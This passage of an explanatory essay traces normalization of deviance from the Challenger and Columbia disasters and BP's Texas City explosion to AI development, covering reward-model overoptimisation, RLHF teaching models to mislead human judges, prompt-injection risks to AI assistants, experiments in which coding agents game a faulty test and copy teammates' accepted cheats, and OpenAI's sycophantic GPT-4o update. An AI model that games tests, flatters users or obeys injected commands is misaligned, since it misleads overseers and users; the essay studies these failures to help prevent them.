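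The temperature data were more informative than the participants realised. They had compared only the flights with damage, which were spread between 53°F and 75°F with no obvious pattern. When the undamaged flights are included, the joints between booster sections had damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all 4 of the flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because investigators chose the temperature groups after the accident. But the data were available that evening, and the rings were at about 31°F when Challenger took off.

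For two years, managers had justified flying with damaged seals by saying that the damage was within their experience. When the engineers used the same reasoning to argue against flying in the cold, which was outside that experience, the managers rejected their argument.

### How foam became a maintenance matter

NASA redesigned the joint and did not fly another shuttle for 32 months. According to Vaughan's *System Effects*, the agency also moved control of the programme to headquarters, created a new safety office, recorded anomalies so that staff could follow trends, and included engineers at every level of the review. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's external fuel tank during launch and struck the shuttle's left wing. Hot air entered the damaged wing on the return to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

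The original rules did not allow the shuttle's fuel tank to shed debris in flight. But on the first mission, in 1981, debris damaged so many of the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles that workers had to replace more than 300. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), shuttles came back with an average of 143 dents. Repairing them became part of preparing for the next flight, and NASA called the damage a "turnaround" issue.

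The way reviewers closed each case encouraged this. In 1983, a 19-by-12-inch piece of foam came off near the struts that joined the tank to the shuttle. Reviewers considered the matter resolved once workers had repaired the tiles, although nobody had corrected the cause. In 1992, after a larger piece came off, one office called the damage an "accepted flight risk", while another decided that it was not a safety issue at all. Either judgment was enough to let the next shuttle fly. After heavy damage in 1997, engineers modified the foam over nine flights, and managers closed the case when shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level", which the board noted was only the level before 1997.

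In October 2002, foam from the same area hit one of the boosters. For the first time, managers did not classify such a loss as an in-flight anomaly, a label that would have required them to resolve it before the next launch. They asked for a report instead, and let its deadline slip until two more shuttles had flown, the second of which was Columbia. They were under pressure to deliver a part for the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and headquarters had sent out a screensaver that counted down to the date. At the next review, NASA's safety office put the chance of this foam staying on at 99%. The board later found that it had come off on 7 of the 72 flights with usable pictures, about 10%.

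The shuttle's survival was weak evidence that the foam was harmless. If each foam loss from this area had a one-in-seven chance of destroying a shuttle, there would still have been a 40% chance of getting through the first six without an accident.

One reform may have made the drift easier. After Challenger, NASA labelled familiar problems "in-family" and unfamiliar ones "out-of-family" so that people would concentrate on the unfamiliar ones. Familiar problems therefore received less attention, and foam strikes were among the most familiar. The new safety office never received the direct authority that the commission had recommended, and local safety offices still got their funding from the activities they were supposed to check. The programme's budget also lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, and NASA passed much of its oversight to contractors.

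The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers had written increasingly worried memos before the Challenger accident. There was no similar series of memos about foam before Columbia, so even managers willing to listen to warnings would not have heard any. The drift affected problems that the shuttle seemed able to tolerate. The board found that NASA did stop flying, sometimes for months, when it discovered faults with an obvious connection to losing a shuttle, such as damaged wiring.

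### A wrong measure at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers restarting a processing unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent stack and ignited. Many of the dead were contractors in temporary offices nearby.

BP had been tracking safety at the refinery largely by counting injuries to individual workers. The rate was well below the industry average, and managers took this as a sign that the plant was safe. But most of the injuries in such figures come from falls, cuts and the like. Preventing explosions, leaks and fires is a different task, known as process safety, and depends on things like maintenance, alarms and equipment design. An independent panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken low injury rates for a sign of good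 process safety across its American refineries.

Minor accidents can become rarer while the risk of a major one grows. Suppose that 30 workers a year have minor accidents at a plant where the chance of an explosion is 1 in 50 each year. Managers hand out better boots, improve the handrails and cut the minor accidents to 15. They also postpone maintenance, which doubles the chance of an explosion to 1 in 25. In 24 years out of 25 there will be no explosion, and anyone who judges safety by the injury figures will conclude that the plant has become safer.

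NASA's engineers had a relevant measure in the depth of erosion, which was important evidence of whether a seal might fail, but they kept changing how much erosion they would accept. BP's managers could have made their injury target stricter every year without learning anything about explosions. Printing the original limit beside the current one would have helped NASA's reviewers see how far they had moved. It would not have helped BP, which needed new measures, such as the number of leaks or overdue inspections.

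An organisation can have both problems at once. The US Chemical Safety Board found that in most of the earlier start-ups it examined at Texas City, operators had also let the liquid rise above the prescribed level. Injury figures could not show that this standard was slipping.

### Pressure towards the boundary

Neither NASA nor BP decided to become less safe. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen offered an explanation for this kind of change in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured work in a space with three boundaries. An organisation that crosses the first runs out of money, one that crosses the second gives its staff more work than they can manage, and one that crosses the third has an accident.

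Managers push work away from the financial boundary by looking for savings, while staff move away from the workload boundary by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both are sensible and people notice the benefits immediately, but both push work towards the third boundary, which nobody can see. Safety campaigns push back, though usually with less force and for less time. Good protection can make the problem worse, because in a plant with several safeguards, a worker who skips one sees no effect and may not know that others have been skipping the rest.

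Rasmussen doubted that stricter rules would stop this drift. He recommended showing people when they are close to the boundary and helping them practise recovering. The model fits NASA's shrinking budget and its launch schedule well, but it also fits almost any other accident. Rasmussen gave no way to measure the distance to the boundary in advance, so an investigator can always say afterwards that an organisation had drifted towards it.

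### Working backwards from disasters

Investigators work backwards from an accident, and in most organisations they will find some deviation that people had come to accept. Suppose that 1,000 organisations each accept a recurring fault, and 10 of them have a serious accident. All 10 investigations would find normalization of deviance, even though 99% of the organisations that accepted a fault had no serious accident. To learn whether accepting faults makes accidents more likely, researchers would also need to follow the organisations that had no accident, as with the medical targets, and those that refused to accept such faults.

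NASA would be a good place to start studying what happens after managers accept an anomaly. Every shuttle mission had anomalies in many parts, and managers accepted a large number of them. Two of those they accepted each destroyed a shuttle, but nobody seems to have followed all the others to find out which were harmless and which NASA corrected.

Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared the launches to Russian roulette. The Columbia board thought this unfair, because someone who plays Russian roulette knows that the gun is loaded. Vaughan argued that some of the signals NASA received were mixed, because a flight with damage was often followed by one without. Others were weak, like the damage after a cold spell that seemed unlikely to recur, and still others were so frequent that they became routine. She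 tried to avoid hindsight by relying on documents written before the accident. This is a strength of her work, although so many documents are available only because there was an accident.

The agreement between Vaughan and the Columbia board is weaker support than it may seem. The board compared its findings with her earlier study, and Vaughan explains in *NASA Revisited* that she joined its staff and wrote a chapter of its report. The foam and O-ring problems have a great deal in common, but the people who compared them already had her theory in mind.

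A rival explanation is groupthink, in which a close-knit group suppresses its doubts. Many social scientists blamed it for the disaster before her book appeared. According to Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*, they pointed to NASA's overconfidence and its treatment of Thiokol's engineers as outsiders. Groupthink might explain some of what happened in the teleconference, although the engineers didn't suppress their doubts. It doesn't explain why the limits had been moving for years.

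The sociologist Charles Perrow made the more serious criticism that Vaughan put too much weight on culture and too little on power. On this view, managers overruled the engineers because they controlled the decision and wanted to launch. There is good evidence for this, since some engineers had not come to see the damage as normal. In July 1985, Boisjoly warned in writing of "loss of human life" if the seals failed, and in October another Thiokol engineer began a report with the word "HELP!"

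Vaughan's account is stronger for the earlier years, when engineers at Thiokol did the calculations that made erosion acceptable, while Perrow's is stronger for the last six months, especially the last night. The two accounts call for different remedies. If people no longer recognise a deviation, an organisation needs outsiders or old records to remind them of the original standard. If engineers recognise it and managers overrule them, someone other than those managers needs the power to stop a launch.

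### A system that looks for its own drift

Airlines are also under heavy pressure to save money, yet over several decades flying has become cheaper and much safer. One reason may be that the industry now tries to learn from mistakes before they cause accidents. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

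The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, was a response to this. Pilots, controllers and others report mistakes and hazards in confidence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, pays for the system, but NASA runs it and removes the names. The FAA will normally not punish someone who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days. This addresses the problem Argyris described, because admitting an error becomes safer than hiding it. The reports also go to people who neither employ the pilots nor enforce the rules.

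The system has collected more than two million reports. They can reveal a hazard, but not how common it is, because people choose what to report. A pilot who no longer notices a deviation won't report it. Airlines therefore also examine recordings from ordinary flights, and these have exposed a clear case of drift. If a plane is too fast, too high or badly aligned as it nears the runway, most airlines require the crew to abandon the landing and try again. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, reported in 2017 that crews did so in only about 3% of such cases. Those who continued nearly always landed safely, and each safe landing seemed to confirm that the rule was too cautious.

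The industry discovered this without a crash, unlike NASA with foam. Deciding what to do was harder. The foundation recommended better compliance but also a revision of the criteria, partly because many pilots considered them unrealistic. Revising them could be a sensible correction of a bad rule, or it could repeat the mistake NASA made in 1984. Only evidence about which approaches are actually dangerous could settle the question. It is also hard to say how much reporting has contributed to safer flying, since aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same period.

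### From O-rings to language models

In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to companies that rely on large language models. Willison (2025) reports in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* that Rehberger argued these companies treat the models' outputs as dependable although the models don't consistently follow instructions. The danger is greatest when an attacker interferes, for example by hiding commands in a web page or email that the model will read. Usually nothing goes wrong, and companies gradually reduce human oversight because "it worked last time".

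Suppose a shop lets an AI assistant read customers' emails and propose refunds, and an employee must approve each one. After three months without problems, the shop drops the approval step for refunds under £50. After six months, it raises the limit to £500. By then the assistant has handled 10,000 refunds without a serious loss. This record is good evidence about the risk from ordinary mistakes, but if nobody has tried to trick the assistant, it is almost no evidence about what would happen if someone did.

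In this respect the AI case may be worse than NASA's, because attackers deliberately look for weak systems and have more reason to do so as the refunds get larger. In other respects the comparison is looser. NASA had a written standard that ruled out any erosion, so investigators could show exactly when managers departed from it. Many companies that use language models have never written down how reliable a model must be before it can act alone, so their problem may be a missing standard rather than one that has slipped. Language models have also improved quickly, so a company that reduces oversight may be responding to a real change, whereas NASA loosened its limits on O-ring damage while the design stayed much the same.

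An analogy like Rehberger's is a reason to investigate and suggests what to look for, but it isn't evidence that a particular company is drifting or that drift will end in disaster. Vaughan explained each case in detail before comparing it with others, because a case may turn out not to be an example of what the researcher expected, as happened to her with Challenger. Experiments in which AI agents cheat more after a teammate gets away with it are more direct evidence, but about the agents rather than the companies that use them.

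A researcher studying a company would need to know what the rule was at first, who relaxed it and what they knew at the time. If the shop dropped the approval step because three months had passed without a complaint, it was reasoning as NASA did about foam strikes. But if it had first paid experts to attack the assistant for a month, and they had failed, the shop had some evidence about the danger.

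## Experiments on AI training and AI agents

Researchers who study AI training can run the same improvement cycle many times, change one step, and measure the result against a standard they chose beforehand. Accident investigators, by contrast, have to reconstruct what people knew before a single event.

### Measuring overoptimisation

To see whether training against a proxy has gone too far, researchers need to know how good the answers really are, but asking people to judge enough of them would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on most of the results. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the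 gold score, which they did not use to train the language model.

The simplest way to optimise is to generate n answers to a prompt and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. As n grew, the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that it fitted the formula

Q = d(α − βd)

where Q is the gain in the gold score and d is the square root of D, the measure of drift used in RLHF. The number α reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly it starts to do harm. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gold score then peaks at a gain of 1 when the proxy picks from about 150 answers. If it picks from 60,000, the gain is only 0.66, although the proxy rates the chosen answer more highly than ever. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve,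 with β log d in place of βd.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both reduced the problem, but adding comparisons helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a much larger gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, if the model can drift far enough to use them. By that rule, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the gain by only about 41%. They also found that the drift developers allow should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because drifting further risks overoptimisation.

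Testing several proxies on a fixed set of answers and training on the most accurate may not avoid these problems. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports an experiment on creative writing in which AI judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold labels more often on a fixed test than judges that gave only a verdict. But language models usually reached higher gold-rated quality when they trained with the verdict-only judges. A fixed test can't cover the new kinds of answer that a model learns to write during training.

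### Four rounds of retraining

The usual remedy is to run RLHF as a cycle, with new comparisons and a new proxy in each round. Gao and colleagues worked out what this should achieve if α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the total gain is

Q = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra rounds add βd log k, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four, or from four to eight.

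Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the process by running it. They trained a small language model for four rounds, each with the same steps:

1. The latest language model writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. A gold model, about 100 times the size of the smallest proxies, picks the better answer in each pair.
3. The researchers train a new proxy on these choices.
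4. They train a language model against the proxy for 6,000 steps, and use the result to write the next round's answers.

This leaves a developer with three choices to make. Wolf and colleagues compared several options for each and ran most combinations eight times, with different random numbers each time.

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train the proxy on | The latest round's, a sample from every round, or all of them so far | Using all of them worked best |
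| How to use earlier proxies | Ignore them, average their scores, take the lowest score, or average the models themselves | Little difference with small proxies, though larger ones gained more from combined scores |
| Where to start the language model | From the previous round's model, from a blend, or from the original model | Starting from the original was the most reliable |

Repeating the cycle clearly helped. In the first round, language models that drifted far from their starting point ended up with negative gold scores. By the fourth round, models that restarted from the original model kept positive gold scores after drifting just as far, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores had narrowed. For most methods the gains faded after about three rounds, which fits the logarithm in Gao and colleagues' formula. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds under every design the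 researchers tested.

Pooling helps partly because it provides more data, giving the proxy four times as many comparisons to learn from by the fourth round. More surprisingly, when Wolf and colleagues sampled the data and continued from the previous round's model, the model could not recover from early overoptimisation, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the last two rounds. Most organisations also start each round from the last one's decision. Unlike an AI developer, who can go back to a saved copy of the original model, a hospital can't return its staff to how they were before the first round.

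### Errors in the gold model

These experiments are good evidence that a cycle can bring a proxy closer to a judge. They cannot show that a cycle can find an error in the judge, because they define a good answer by the gold model's score. The gold model corresponds to the setting in the thermostat example.

Suppose the gold model scores a confident guess higher than an honest "I don't know". In each round, the proxy predicts these scores more accurately, and the language model learns to bluff. The gap between proxy and gold shrinks, so the researchers report progress. Gao and colleagues note that labels can also differ from what people actually want, and that their set-up does not capture this. One of their examples is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

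Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reversed 25% of a simulated judge's verdicts at random, because human judges often agree with each other only 60–75% of the time. They then trained five proxy reward models on the same comparisons and gave each answer the lowest of their five scores. This practically eliminated overoptimisation when the proxies picked the best of n answers. The result may not hold for mistakes that most judges share, because all five proxies would learn them, whereas random mistakes tend to cancel out as the data grow.

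Training can also turn a slight shared bias into a strong one. Suppose that judges who see two otherwise equal answers choose the one that agrees with the user 55% of the time. In the usual reward model, the agreeable answer then scores about 0.2 higher. If the penalty for drift, λ, is 0.1, fully optimising the reward multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. A model that agreed with users half the time before training would now agree 88% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes in general how biased comparisons produce a biased reward and then a more biased model. Whether RLHF makes a model more or less sycophantic depends on the bias in the comparisons, according to a survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). If the judges had chosen the disagreeing answer 55% of the time, the trained model would agree only 12% of the time.

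### When people approve of wrong answers

To detect the judges' errors, researchers need a third measure that depends on neither the judges nor the proxy. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two tasks with known answers. In one, a language model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and people had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and computing students had ten minutes to check it.

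After training, people approved of the models' programs 14 percentage points more often and of their answers about stories 6 to 9 points more often, but the models were barely more accurate. A team that tracked only approval would have reported a successful cycle. People also became worse at spotting mistakes. They accepted 48% of wrong programs, up from 30% before training. For wrong answers about stories, the share they accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another.

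The evidence is weaker than it first appeared. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, had planned to extend the work and reran the training on stories. Their trained models nearly always chose the same letter, either A or B, whatever the question. They found that the code cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions could no longer be answered. The reward model never received the stories, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

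When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer language model and let it reason step by step, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and higher reward no longer came with lower accuracy. Wen and colleagues had told them that the missing information was part of the design, because real judges often can't read everything. That is true of many judges, but a reward model without access to the story can't score correct answers even slightly higher than wrong ones. The original study is therefore better evidence about judges who can't check an answer than about RLHF in general. The new results don't refute it, because Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three experiments, and not the part with human judges. Also, in the programming task, the missing information affected only about a third of the problems.

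They also agree that training on feedback can reward a model for misleading people, and that this has happened in deployed products whose developers trained on users' reactions. (OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is the best-known case of an over-agreeable model.)

More recent work has focused on users. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared versions of GPT-5.4-mini given different instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, a version told to put accuracy before agreement was accurate 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the model with no special instructions and 9% for a version told to agree. Nearly 400 people then each used one version to discuss policy questions or improve an email. They found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the model with no special instructions.

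A developer who kept whichever version users rated highest would therefore have dropped the most accurate one. But the users may not have been mistaken, because they were discussing opinions and emails, not the questions in the accuracy test, and their final emails were about equally good whichever version they used. They may have disliked the most accurate version's manner, which a developer could perhaps change without making it less accurate. Telling the model to be more agreeable than usual did not significantly improve its ratings, so users don't simply prefer more flattery.

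People may also recognise that an assistant is unreliable and still follow it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how often their assistant was wrong. Those who had used an unhelpful assistant gave it 5.6, compared with 3.0 for a helpful one. The unhelpful assistant still persuaded them 61% of the time on the last question, more than chance would explain. They also had trouble telling whether it was making mistakes or had been instructed to mislead them. A developer could learn from their complaints that something was wrong, but not whether to correct the assistant's knowledge or its goal.

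### How cheating spreads among agents

AI agents now do much of the work in some improvement cycles, including writing code, testing it and reviewing each other's results. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what happens when such agents face a wrong target. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, and set each experiment's design and predictions in advance.

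Every agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. Agents were instructed not to bypass the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the faulty test. Agents cheated by writing code to produce the wrong answer the test expected.

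Most experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When it worked alone, it cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 agents did. Although the stated goal was to follow the rule against cheating, many agents worked to meet the condition for acceptance instead.

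Agents could also read a record of what their teammates had submitted, and this had a much larger effect. These results come from several experiments with gpt-5.6-luna, so small differences between the rows may mean little:

| What the agent saw | Share who cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
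| An accepted cheat, and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| A cheat with no verdict, and the same warning | 20% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Vaid suggests that agents learned from the record both that cheating was permitted and how to do it. Agents copied the same cheat far more often when the record marked it as accepted. But most agents still copied it in the experiments where an automatic label marked it as rejected, perhaps because the record showed them how to pass a test that honest code always failed. Even seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0% to 14%.

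The AI reviewer, which was also gpt-5.6-luna, approved only 1 of the 172 cheats it read, so the same model could recognise a cheat when reviewing and still commit one when working. Rejection did little to stop agents from trying the cheat, but it could still have kept nearly all the cheats out of the finished product. If the reviewer had been equally strict with the 59 agents that went on to cheat, it would probably have let none of their work through.

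Warnings worked best before anyone had accepted the cheat. In teams where the record contained no verdicts and one member had cheated, 61 of 80 agents copied the cheat when nobody objected, 12 did so after one warning, and 2 did so after two warnings. Once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, most agents ignored a warning. Thiokol's engineers faced a similar difficulty when they objected to the Challenger launch after reviewers had accepted damaged seals for years.

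Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The evidence on whether cheating persists is mixed. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then moved to a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the difference almost disappeared. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

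Other models behaved differently. With an empty record, gpt-4.1 cheated 9% of the time and gpt-5.6-terra 17%. After one accepted cheat appeared in the record, they cheated 86% and 58% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. So not every AI agent copies a teammate's cheating, though Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and can't say what made it different.

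### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Other kinds of failure do affect Claude models. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) used five Claude models to compare single agents with teams of agents running the same model. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. They were told to ensure that at least 95% of sepsis cases were treated, at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

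The agents could not meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Sending the other 73 home cost $500 each. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average was

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose between missing patients with sepsis and overspending. In each team, a manager divided the work into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders. Teams generally missed more sepsis cases than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. With Sonnet 4.6, it was only about 1 point lower.

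In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to attract views while avoiding misinformation. The most popular articles were mostly misinformation. The gap between teams and single agents was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, while the other models' teams did 12 to 17 points worse than single agents. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable model will work more safely in a team, or that a good result on one task will carry over to another.

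Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. They had another AI model read the agents' records. On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Teams tested less often even though a run counted as tested if any agent had tested the software, which gave a team of nine more chances than a single agent. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the average gap from 24 points to 4. The same explanation worked less well for the recommender.

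This analysis may be subject to hindsight bias, as accident investigations are, because the model reading the records had access to each run's outcome. The researchers tried to limit this bias by requiring the model to support each finding with a quotation.

They also tried several remedies. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Group chats helped some models on the sepsis task but were unreliable overall. It worked better to make one coder responsible for the safety of the finished product and let that coder change any part of it, though not for every model. The most reliable remedy kept this safety lead and also had the manager write out the requirements for a safe system before dividing the work. Even with both measures, Opus 4.6 teams were 8 points behind single agents on the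 recommender.

A safety lead has a reason to look at the whole system and the authority to act on what it finds. A reviewer can ask a coder to change one part, but if every part works as specified and the combination is dangerous, the reviewer may not know whose work to send back.

Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent's behaviour as their standard, so closing the gap does not prove that a team made the right choice. Someone who thought the single agents spent too much on unnecessary treatment could prefer the teams' software. The scores also do not show whether any agent told its user that the two goals conflicted, which may have been the most useful thing it could do.

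### Running an improvement cycle with agents

Suppose the video company from the earlier example has a team of AI agents run its improvement cycle. One plans changes to the recommender, several write the code, and others review it. They keep a shared record of every update and whether it passed. If an update raises watch time by exploiting a fault in the measurement, and the agents record it as a success, other agents may copy it within hours.

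Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before the work is accepted. Srinivasan and colleagues' results support giving one agent responsibility for the effect on viewers and the power to change any part of the system. The company could also test its chosen model in a team before relying on it, since models differ so much.

Hidden tests would not help if the company were measuring the wrong thing. An update that really did raise watch time, by keeping people watching videos they regretted, would also pass a hidden test of watch time. To correct that, an agent would have to report that the target was wrong, and someone would have to change it. Vaid's agents could make such a report, but the experiments ended without anyone repairing the test. Their target was also unusually easy to question, because the expected answer contradicted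 the problem they were given. In the recommender's case, the evidence against raising watch time is in the viewer survey, not in the code.

The experiments also used short tasks in simulated workplaces, with no real patients or viewers. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it would begin in ordinary work. Every task had a faulty test, which makes honest work look less successful than it usually is. However, deployed agents may work together for months and share a memory, which could give a bad habit more time to spread.

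A more direct experiment would have teams of agents run an improvement cycle for many rounds, half with a good target and half with a bad one. Only an outside source, such as a viewer survey, would show which targets were bad. Some teams would be allowed to change the target, some could only report a problem, and some could do neither. Researchers would count how often each kind of team corrected a bad target and how often it abandoned a good one.

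## How AI developers have found and revised faulty goals

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Most of OpenAI's tests had shown an improvement, but the company began withdrawing the update three days later. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them even when they were wrong. OpenAI then published two accounts of the mistake, so outsiders can study a commercial developer's improvement cycle that had a faulty goal.

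### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year since the model's launch. To make such an update, staff often test many small training changes separately, then combine them into one model and evaluate it. The training rewards the model for several things, including answering correctly, being safe, following the Model Spec and giving responses that users like.

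In the April update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The update also included changes involving the model's memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI also thought the ratings had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

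Changes that pass testing individually can still fail in combination. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the scores 0.4 points in favour of the flattering answer. With any one change, the honest answer still leads by 0.6 points, so testing that change alone would reveal no problem. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points.

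Ratings from users also differ from the contractors' comparisons in standard RLHF, because the person who rates an answer is usually the person who asked for it. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks that this overlap probably leads to sycophancy. A contractor who judges feedback on a stranger's business plan has no particular reason to prefer praise. Lambert suspects that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' ratings and then overoptimised against it. This fits the experiments on reward models, but OpenAI's account doesn't go into that much detail.

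Before the launch, the new model did well on fixed sets of test questions and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried it and OpenAI compared their ratings, preferences and usage. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. Expert testers also talked to the model, and some reported that it "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

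The A/B test was much less independent of the company than it seemed. It counted thumbs-up ratings, which engineers had just trained the model to earn, so a high rating could simply mean that the training had worked. Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never trained on the ratings in this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years.

An OpenAI model had good scores, but a few testers had doubts about it that they could not measure, and the company had to decide whether to hold it back. OpenAI launched the model because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". Lambert points out that the company had perhaps hundreds of measurements, and that AI researchers are used to trusting measurements over a gut feeling. Roger Boisjoly had faced a similar difficulty at Thiokol when he could not quantify the danger of launching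 Challenger in the cold.

The testers' doubts look more persuasive in hindsight than they would have at the time. Lambert notes that new models often seem odd and that it is hard to tell exactly what is wrong with them. To judge the decision fairly, we would need to know how many earlier models made testers uneasy but caused no trouble.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and other signals had made the problem clear, and late that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Doctors had needed years to discover that some of their targets were wrong, but OpenAI had the advantage of about 500 million weekly ChatGPT users, many of whom could recognise the flattery, and it could bring back the old model. If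 the update had made answers slightly more misleading in a way that users enjoyed, OpenAI might not have found the problem this way.

The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so OpenAI's stated goal was sound on this point. The faults were in the operative goal, which included both the new reward and a launch rule that let users' approval outweigh the testers' doubts. This made the error easier to correct, because the company already agreed that flattery was bad and only had to be persuaded that its model was flattering people.

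### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI announced its remedies in two stages. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on 29 April, was short and mainly about the model, while the fuller account of 2 May dealt mainly with how the company tests and approves updates.

| Remedy | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before every launch | Adds a check |
| Improve the fixed tests and A/B tests, and test compliance with more of the Model Spec | Adds or improves checks |
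| Let volunteers try some models early and comment on them | Adds a check |
| Give testers' judgement more weight in the final decision | Launch rule |
| Let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a launch, even if A/B results are good | Launch rule |
| Give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using their feedback | Reward |
| Refine training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy | Possibly the reward |

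OpenAI also promised to explain updates more fully and to give users more control over the model's personality, but neither measure changes what the company trains the default model to do.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, criticised the second account because OpenAI had not promised to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. He wanted the company to use them only to assess its models. The criticism is largely fair. All the process changes in the second account are checks, launch rules or better communication, and OpenAI's clearest promise about the reward, made in the first account, was to weigh feedback differently. OpenAI can reasonably reply that discarding the ratings would lose useful information, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it could keep the ratings without training on them.

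Long-term satisfaction is probably a better proxy than an immediate rating, but it is still a proxy, and it takes longer to measure. For example, someone whose chatbot has praised their business plan for six months may be very satisfied until the business fails.

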